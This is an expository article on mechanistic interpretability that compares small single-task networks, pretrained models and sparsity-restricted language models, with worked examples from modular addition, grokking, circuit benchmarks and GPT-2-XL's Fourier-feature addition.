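# Training small models from scratch versus using pretrained models for mechanistic interpretability

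## The choice of model and the concepts needed to follow it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network and change some of them to see what happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires such work to deal with the model's internal parts and to support claims about cause and effect. Most current work concerns language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text.

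Suppose a researcher wants to explain how a language model that writes Python code closes a string with the right quotation mark, which must match the single or double quote that opened it. The researcher must first decide which network to study.

### Three networks to choose from

One option is to train a small network only on this task. Because the researcher knows the structure of the data, they know in advance what a correct solution has to compute. Other networks of this kind do modular arithmetic or predict the state of a game board. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) object in *Sparse Transformer* that such networks do not process natural language, so it is unclear how findings about them carry over to real models.

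Another option is to use a pretrained model without modifying it. Somebody else has trained it on a broad collection of text, usually without trying to make it interpretable. If a researcher can explain its behaviour, the explanation applies to a system that people actually use. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, attribute the difficulty of finding such an explanation to the standard training objective, which rewards correct predictions but not an internal organisation that a person could read. Methods applied after training assume that such an organisation exists and try to recover it. Madsen and colleagues add that two models with identical performance can differ in their internal mechanisms, so an explanation of one may be false of the other. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the true units of a pretrained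 model, so a researcher cannot tell whether the units an analysis proposes are real or a by-product of the method.

The remaining option is to train a language model from scratch on ordinary text, under a restriction that makes it easier to interpret. Weight sparsity fixes most connections between units at zero, and activation sparsity allows only a few neurons to be active on any one input. Barez and colleagues contrast these structural restrictions with restrictions on meaning, which force a prediction to pass through concepts that people have listed beforehand. Structural restrictions leave the model free to form features that nobody expected. A fixed list of concepts prevents this, but it suits a researcher who already knows which concepts matter. The drawback of training from scratch is that the researcher must pay to train a new model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse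 transformers have interpretable circuits*, concede that their weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

The small single-task network and the restricted language model are both purpose-built models, since the researcher trains them and chooses their data or architecture with understanding in mind. The options differ in how much the researcher controls:

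| | Small network for one task | Pretrained model | Restricted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The researcher writes or generates all of it | The developer's choice, often not public | The researcher picks a text corpus |
| Size | Free, usually tiny | Fixed, sometimes very large | As large as the budget allows |
| Architecture | Free | Fixed | Standard design plus the restriction |
| Training history | Complete | The final model, at times with earlier saved copies | Complete |

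### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of *d* numbers, the token embedding. At every position in the text the model then maintains a vector of length *d*, which researchers call the residual stream. The stream starts out as the embedding. Each layer adds to it twice, first the output of an attention module and then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

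h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Components only add to the stream, so its value at any depth is the embedding plus everything earlier components have added. A researcher can therefore ask how much one component contributed to a prediction. The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. For a fixed input, this step nearly multiplies everything by a constant, and most analyses treat it that way.

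An attention module contains several attention heads, and only the heads move information from one position to another. At every position, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at that position and at each earlier one, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, converts the result to length *d* and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. A head could solve the string problem if the query at the end of the string matched the key at the opening quotation mark and the value there recorded which kind of mark it was.

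The MLP works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its row with the stream, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function σ to get its activation. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then multiplies its column of W₂ by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Each neuron therefore has a pattern it detects (its row) and a vector it adds (its column).

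Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for units of this sort because the function σ acts on each one individually. By contrast, one could rotate all the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and end up with the same model. So it makes sense to ask what a neuron in the MLP responds to, but the same question about, say, the 40th number in the stream may have no interesting answer.

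After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the final stream with a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, the logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xⁱ | x¹ … xⁱ⁻¹)

that is, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats at that position. An average loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent. Differences that look small can matter: a rise of 0.1 nats means that the model gives correct tokens roughly 10 per cent less probability.

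### Features, neurons and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "inside a quotation", but the exact definition is not settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and find fault with each. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", although it is plainly a mixture. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any that a network has learned to represent but people have not yet discovered, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict how a protein folds. They use the third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admit that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature must change the associated behaviour.

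Most methods also assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation vector is then a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is that feature's strength. This assumption may hold for some features and fail for others.

A monosemantic neuron responds to a single feature. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose highest values fall on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". Its lowest values fall mostly on "is" and "are", but the nonlinear function that follows flattens large negative values to almost nothing. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as verbs of speech and the names of rivers. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions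 by representing them as overlapping directions.

A circuit is the set of parts and connections that together produce one behaviour. In Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' circuit for closing strings, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Some researchers treat whole attention heads and MLPs as the parts, while Gao, Rajaram and colleagues count single neurons and channels as parts and single nonzero weights as connections. Comparing circuit sizes therefore means little unless both counts use the same kind of part, since a circuit of twelve heads is not as small as a circuit of twelve neurons. Some circuits account for the answer to one prompt, and others account for a task across many examples, which is a stronger claim.

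### Testing an explanation

Researchers use ablation to find out whether a part of a model matters. They replace the part's activation with a constant and observe how the output changes. If a model can no longer close strings correctly when a certain neuron's output is set to zero, that neuron plays some role in closing strings.

Korznikov and colleagues set the constant to zero, while Gao, Rajaram and colleagues use the unit's average activation over the training text. Zero suits a neuron that is inactive most of the time. But if a unit's activation always stays near 5, zero gives the rest of the model an input it has never received, and the damage may come more from the unfamiliar input than from the lost information. The average avoids this problem for such a unit, but a unit that is always either 0 or 10 can average 5, a value it never takes. A common alternative, activation patching,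 uses the activation from a run on a different input, such as a string that opens with the other kind of quotation mark.

Ablation is also the usual way to test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that the model really performs. Korznikov and colleagues compute two ratios for a circuit. Let P_full be the probability that the intact model gives to the correct token, P_circuit the probability when everything outside the circuit is zero, and P_ablated the probability when the circuit itself is zero. Then

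F = P_circuit / P_full and C = P_ablated / P_full

In an invented example, the intact model gives the right quotation mark a probability of 0.80, the circuit alone gives it 0.76, and the model without the circuit gives it 0.08. F is then 0.95 and C is 0.10, so the circuit is nearly sufficient for the behaviour, which largely disappears without it. F can exceed 1 when the parts outside the circuit, on balance, lower the probability of the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues call F faithfulness and C completeness, so low completeness is good in their terms, but Barez and colleagues use completeness to mean the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for, which should be high.

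F is informative only together with the circuit's size, because the entire network, taken as its own circuit, has an F of exactly 1 and explains nothing. Madsen and colleagues require more than these ratios measure. They define an explanation as faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how an intervention will change the output, and if training has prepared the model for the altered states that the intervention creates. Setting neurons to zero in an ordinary pretrained model fails the second condition, regardless of F.

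Faithfulness concerns a whole explanation. To measure whether individual units are understandable, across thousands of them, researchers use an automated interpretability score. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues use, a language model reads the passages on which a neuron is most active and writes a short description. It is then given 20 new passages, 10 on which the neuron is active and 10 on which it is inactive, and sorts them using only the description. If the description is "words for loud noises" and the language model sorts 17 of the 20 correctly, the neuron scores 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

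This procedure has two limits. It picks the active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds, so a neuron with one clear meaning at high activation and a mix of others at low activation can still score well. The score also measures only when a neuron is active, so a neuron with a perfect score might have no effect on the model's output.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study a pretrained model cannot redesign its neurons. They can train a second network that rewrites the model's activations in more readable terms, and the standard network for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given an activation vector h, an SAE computes

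z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line encodes h as a much longer list of numbers, one for each entry in a dictionary of candidate features. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the others to zero. The second line decodes the list by multiplying each remaining number by its feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec. The sum of these scaled columns, plus a constant, is the reconstruction ĥ. For example, a vector of 1,000 numbers might become a sum of 30 features from a dictionary of 16,000. Training pushes ĥ towards h. Earlier SAEs used a penalty on the total size of z instead of TopK. The penalty also produced zeros, but it shrank the activations of features that were clearly present. A related network, the transcoder, imitates a layer's computation rather than just reconstructing its output.

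The reconstruction error measures how far ĥ is from h, usually as the squared distance between them divided by the variance of the activations. An error of 0 means a perfect copy, and an error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always returning the average activation. Even a small error can lose something important, so researchers also run the original model with ĥ in place of h and measure its loss. In another invented example, the loss is 3.0 nats normally, 5.0 nats with the activations ablated and 3.2 nats with the reconstruction, so the SAE recovers 90 per cent of the performance lost to ablation.

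The explanation leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, treat this as a basic weakness of analysis after training, since the SAE approximates the model's computation but isn't part of it. They consider a model interpretable by design if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one of them directly changes the prediction.

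### Interpretability cost

Restricting a model usually makes it worse at prediction for the same compute. The interpretability cost is the size of this gap, measured as either the extra loss at equal compute or the extra compute needed for equal loss. Both are measured relative to a dense model, an ordinary network with no limit on its nonzero weights or active neurons.

Extra loss and extra compute can give very different impressions of the same model. In a made-up example, a dense model reaches a loss of 3.00 nats after 1,000 hours of training on a given chip, and a restricted model reaches 3.06 nats in the same time. The restricted model's loss is only 0.06 nats, or 2 per cent, higher, but loss falls slowly at this stage of training. If each doubling of compute lowers the restricted model's loss by 0.02 nats, it needs three doublings to catch up, which means 8,000 hours, or eight times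 the compute. The reverse can happen with very small models, whose loss still falls steeply. A gap of 0.30 nats looks large, but a single doubling may close it.

This also complicates any claim about what happens as models grow. Madsen and colleagues ask whether the gap is a fixed offset or a growing penalty. A gap that stays constant in nats is a fixed offset in that unit, but it may well be a growing penalty when measured in doublings, because each further nat takes more doublings to gain as loss curves flatten.

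The baseline matters for measuring the restriction's benefits as well as its drawbacks. A weak model may have simple internals because it has learned less, so finding that a restricted model is easier to read than a much better dense model doesn't show that the restriction is responsible. Korznikov and colleagues, like Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, therefore compare their models with dense ones of similar loss. Korznikov and colleagues also include a dense model with the same number of neurons, which separates the effect of the restriction from the effect of having more neurons.

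## Small networks trained on a single task

The most complete explanations in mechanistic interpretability are of small networks trained on one narrow task. The best-known example is a transformer that performs modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P. On a clock face, P is 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained such a transformer with P = 113 and worked out from its weights how it finds the answer.

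With P = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network receives each sum as three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. It has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, a 128-dimensional residual stream, and no layer normalisation. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the sums for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the rest. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so only weights that help lower the loss stay large.

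### Addition as rotation

The embedding places each number on several circles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The number a is mapped to the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), which lies at angle wa on a circle of radius 1. Since 2π is a full turn, 113 would land on the same point as 0, and any two numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 share a point. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, in order. With k = 14, each step is 14 times as long, so they go round 14 times. There are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same circle. The network relies on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

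The attention heads and the MLP then add the two angles. They have only the coordinates to work with, so they use two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each product on the right has one factor that depends on a and another that depends on b, so a purely linear layer cannot compute it. An attention head can compute such products because it multiplies values by attention weights that depend on the input. The nonlinear function in the MLP can also approximate a product.

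The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network stores in its output weights, so it can compute cos(w(a + b − c)) as a weighted sum. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct answer. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

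### Working out 8 + 7 modulo 12 by hand

For P = 12 and k = 1, the number n sits at an angle of 30n degrees. So 8 sits at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866), and 7 sits at 210°, with coordinates (−0.866, −0.5). The first two identities give

cos = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, the position of 3. A candidate c scores 0 × cos(30c°) + 1 × sin(30c°), which is 1 for c = 3 but still 0.87 for its neighbours 2 and 4.

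The correct answer wins by a small margin, and the margin shrinks as P grows. With P = 113 and a single frequency, the closest wrong answers score 0.9985. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the remedy, which is to do the same addition on several circles that turn at different speeds. The effect is easy to see in the small example, with the frequencies 1, 3 and 5:

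| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

A wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another, while the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

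The number of circles needed grows slowly with P. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that m randomly chosen frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For P = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six random frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance of a lead above 0.6. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies, which is close to this number.

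### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues began by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding. Only six frequencies had substantial amplitude, and five of them matter later in the network. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55 per cent of the weights' size. A formula with one coefficient per frequency explains 95 per cent of the variance in all 1.4 million logits (113 candidates for each of the 12,769 sums).

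A pattern in the weights might have no effect on the answers, so the researchers also replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss:

| Change to the network | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with a formula in one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
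| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten directions raises the network's loss above the ln 113 = 4.73 nats it would get by guessing at random. Keeping only the parts the explanation predicts makes the network perform slightly better than when it is intact, so the rest is noise that slightly hurts performance.

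The evidence is weaker for the middle step, in which the neurons produce the products. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron with a formula that contains products of waves in a and b. McCracken and colleagues instead model a first-layer neuron as one wave in a plus one wave in b, with no product. The models differ partly because this sum describes the input to the ReLU function, while Nanda and colleagues fitted its output. But they also differ on how much attention has computed before the MLP.

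A simpler network without attention shows how neurons alone can multiply. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron learned a single frequency. Its input weights followed a cosine wave shifted by an angle φ, and its output weights followed one shifted by 2φ.

The doubled angle makes sense if the neuron squares its input, the case He and colleagues analyse mathematically. The input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), and its square contains the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying this term by the output weight cos(wc + 2φ) gives half of cos(w(a + b − c)), plus a term that still depends on φ. The terms that depend on φ cancel across many neurons whose angles φ are evenly spread, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote among noisy voters. The square also leaves two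 unwanted terms that peak at c = 2a and c = 2b, with half the height of the correct peak. For 8 + 7 modulo 12, these false peaks would lie at 4 and 2. They are too small to change the answer, but because of them He and colleagues call the function the network computes a flawed indicator of the correct sum.

### Memorising first, generalising later

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could follow its development during training. The network reaches 100 per cent accuracy on its training sums early, but its accuracy on the other sums stays low until around epoch 10,000, when it rises steeply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

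To look behind the accuracy curves, Nanda and colleagues computed two further losses. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits, so it falls when the rotation algorithm starts to work. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures performance on the training data, so it stays low as long as memorised answers suffice. Together they divide the training into phases:

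- Until about epoch 1,400 the training loss and the excluded loss fall together. The network memorises and makes no use of the key frequencies.
- Until about epoch 9,400 the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly move. The network is gradually switching to rotation.
- Until about epoch 14,000 weight decay removes the memorised answers, and the test loss drops suddenly.

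So the abrupt improvement comes at the end of a gradual process that the accuracy curves do not show. But the key frequencies came from the finished network, so nobody could have computed these losses during training. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the drop will occur.

Weight decay, or some other constraint on the weights, is necessary for grokking in their experiments. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that this is because memorising needs larger weights with every additional training example, whereas a general algorithm needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above some training set size, the general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it.

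It is less clear when the algorithm first appears. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines MLPs trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalised, with an accuracy of 0.40 per cent. When the researchers measured the angle of each neuron's wave and built an idealised network with the same angles, it reached 95.8 per cent. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. The idealised network succeeded partly because the researchers supplied clean waves of the right form, but the angles came from the failed network, and random angles would not have added up correctly.

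### One task, several algorithms

A complete explanation of one network may not apply to another, even one trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. A transformer with ordinary attention matched the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. They held the attention weights constant in another transformer, which removed the most direct way to multiply. It still learned the task, using a different method that they call the Pizza.

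The Pizza algorithm uses the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour circle, 8 and 7 sit at 240° and 210°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, the position of 3. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This takes averages and absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

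The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 sum to 8, and 2 and 8 sum to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The Pizza's logit equals the Clock's cosine multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to test which formula fit the constant-attention network. After they reduced the network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explained 75.4 per cent. Here too, using more circles compensates for the weakness. The network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

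When Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and ordinary attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch. Pizza and Clock describe a network only if its embeddings form circles. By the researchers' strict criterion, 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers met this condition across the settings they tried, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. They left the others for future study. So even among networks that solve this one task perfectly, only a minority are well explained.

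Researchers still disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the inputs to the MLP neurons in the two networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation within a group of neurons of the same frequency, and the points formed the filled disc expected from the Pizza. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. McCracken and colleagues likewise regard all the known solutions as versions of one general procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and only the correct answer is in every set.

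This is good evidence that the networks represent their inputs in similar ways. The difference in outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured remains, though, and we learn less about any one network from a procedure general enough to cover them all. More worrying for this comparison, experts interpreted the same published weights differently, even though this is about the easiest setting in the field.

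Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked at variation between random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial weights. They used a broader family of tasks, the composition of elements of a group. In their main example the elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and the network must predict the single rearrangement that equals doing b and then a. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix ρ, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing rearrangements. The proposed algorithm looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score

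tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. The score is highest when the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which means that c is the correct answer. Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

Several sets of matrices are suitable, and they play the part that frequencies play in modular addition. The main network used two. One consists of single-entry matrices, with +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The other consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Ablating the 4 × 4 matrix product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while ablating the single-entry one raised it only to 0.0009. Over 50 seeds with the same architecture and task, networks differed in which sets they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the general algorithm is universal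 but its details are arbitrary, so analysing one network is not enough to understand the others. The general algorithm is also in doubt because, according to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found that they sort the elements into subsets instead of multiplying matrices.

He and colleagues can explain part of the arbitrariness. In their network, all frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that happens to start out strongest and best aligned between input and output weights wins. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with 12,000 parameters, shows that even the order in which a computer adds up numbers, or the device it runs on, can decide whether a given seed groks. The proportion of seeds that grok does not detectably change. Researchers therefore need many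 runs to support a claim about how networks learn a task, but not a claim about one trained network.

### Networks with a mechanism known in advance

Researchers had to infer the algorithm in all these cases, and the dispute over the Clock shows that they may infer it wrongly. A network whose mechanism is certain helps in testing a method of analysis. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do.

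One example is a program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Tracr would use an MLP to write 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head to average these values over all positions up to the current one. A method for finding circuits should return exactly these two parts. Researchers can count the parts it misses or wrongly includes, which they can't do with a pretrained model.

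Compiled weights differ from trained ones because the compiler gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream. Most weights are exactly zero, no two features overlap, and no component duplicates another. Nothing in training favours this structure. Training spreads a variable over many coordinates and leaves remnants of earlier solutions, such as the memorised sums in modular addition. A method may therefore pass the test only because compiled networks are so orderly. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot find the circuit in a compiled network is unlikely to find one in a trained network.

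The networks in InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, have more realistic weights. They learn by gradient descent, but training also makes them contain a given circuit. The researchers replace the activation of one part of the circuit with its activation from a run on another input. They then penalise any difference between the network's output and what the specified program would output if the corresponding variable were replaced in the same way. They also penalise any change in the output when they replace activations outside the circuit. The resulting weights are distributed like those of ordinary networks, but the researchers still know which parts affect the output. Some of the networks implement small Tracr programs, and one performs indirect object identification, the task of working out which of two named people received something.

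The extra penalties still make InterpBench's models differ from ordinarily trained ones, because they confine the computation to the assigned parts. The specification also assigns each variable to an attention head or MLP without defining how its neurons encode the variable. InterpBench can therefore show whether a method finds the right components, but it is less useful for checking claims about individual features.

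### From single tasks to simple stories

Small single-task networks allow experiments that are impractical for large models. Nanda and colleagues could test their explanation on every sum in the task, so they did not need a representative sample. Their transformer has fewer than 250,000 weights. Training at this scale takes so little compute that Chughtai and colleagues could repeat it 50 times, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could compare hundreds of circuits.

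These networks lack most of what makes language models hard to explain. Their neurons serve only one task, so there is little pressure to represent unrelated features with the same neurons. Nanda and colleagues note that even their analysis of a small network took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

They also knew what kind of mathematics to look for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows why this matters. A one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 seems to use nearly every frequency, which earlier work had taken as a sign that multiplication involves a less interpretable algorithm than addition. But multiplication becomes addition of exponents when the numbers are written as powers of the same number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Reordering the numbers by their exponents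 left only a few frequencies, and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network had looked disorderly because the analysis used the wrong coordinates, and for language nobody knows the right ones in advance.

The TinyStories dataset lets researchers keep networks small and still study real text. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li created it in 2023 by having large language models write short stories with the vocabulary of a young child. They found that models with under 10 million parameters could learn to write similar stories that were fluent and consistent, which models of that size cannot do after training on ordinary web text. A model trained on TinyStories has to handle grammar, keep track of characters and predict plausible events, so many abilities share the same neurons.

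Researchers can still train such models repeatedly. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, some of them dense and others with only a few neurons active at a time. Each model processed about 4.9 billion tokens. All used the same random seed and data order, so differences between them reflect the design and not chance, but the experiment doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds. The researchers also published checkpoints saved at every tenth of training. Unlike with modular addition, no one can list every possible story or write down the correct algorithm for continuing one.

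## The same task in a purpose-built and in a pretrained model

To find out what pretraining changes, researchers have compared purpose-built and pretrained models on adding two whole numbers and on working out which of two people received something. The addition comparison is better controlled because *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu et al., 2024) compares the same architecture with and without pretraining.

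Their main model is GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a small dataset for one task. Each question asks for the sum of two numbers between 0 and 260 in one of five wordings, such as "Put together 15 and 93". GPT-2-XL has a single token for every number up to 520, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step. After fine-tuning on 27,400 questions, it answered 99.74 per cent of new ones correctly.

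### How the pretrained model adds 15 and 93

Zhou and colleagues first applied the output weights to the residual stream after each layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30 the answer is usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum. They then did the same with the output of each attention module and MLP. Some of these outputs raise the logits of all numbers close to 108, while others raise the logits of all numbers with the right remainder after division by a particular number, whatever their size. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 raises those of numbers with the right remainders after division by 5 and by 10.

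Both patterns are waves over the possible answers. The prominent high-frequency features have periods (the distance from one peak to the next) of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, while the low-frequency features have periods of up to 520.

The remainders for 15 + 93 are easy to find. Both numbers are odd, so the sum is even. They leave 0 and 3 after division by 5, so the sum leaves 3. They end in 5 and 3, so the sum ends in 8. A wave with period T that peaks at the right remainder gives a candidate answer c the score

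cos(2π(c − 108)/T)

If the periods 10, 5 and 2 all have the same weight, which is a simplification, the scores near 108 are:

| Candidate c | T = 10 | T = 5 | T = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 107 or 109 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 0.12 |
| 106 or 110 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 105 or 111 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −2.12 |
| 98 or 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The correct answer, 108, scores much higher than its neighbours but the same as 98 and 118. The low-frequency features have to separate it from those two, and a rough estimate is enough. If their estimate is 111, which is 3 too high, the nearest number ending in 8 is still 108. Any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum gives the right answer.

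The low-frequency features would often give wrong answers on their own. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 gives 109 a score of 0.99993, so a tiny error in the weights moves the peak to another number. When Zhou and colleagues kept only this wave, the model was wrong on more than 96 per cent of questions, although its answers clustered around the correct ones.

To test the account on all the questions, they removed either the low or the high frequencies from the outputs of the attention modules, the MLPs or both. The intact model's accuracy was 99.74 per cent.

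| Frequencies removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| High | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The kind of mistake also changed as expected. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still ended in the right digit. Without high frequencies in attention, they were off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum and attention mainly determines its remainders. But the MLPs must also contribute to the remainders, as the one in layer 33 does, because removing high frequencies from both kinds of module does much more damage than removing them from attention alone.

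### The same architecture without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the addition questions from random initial weights. It reached 94.44 per cent accuracy, and every wrong answer was within 2 of the correct one. Neither its number embeddings nor its module outputs contained the high-frequency features. The MLP in layer 40 determined the answer by itself.

This network uses only the estimate of size, which is precise enough to give the right answer most of the time. Its mechanism is simpler than the pretrained model's, but it gets about one question in 18 wrong, compared with one in 385 for the pretrained model.

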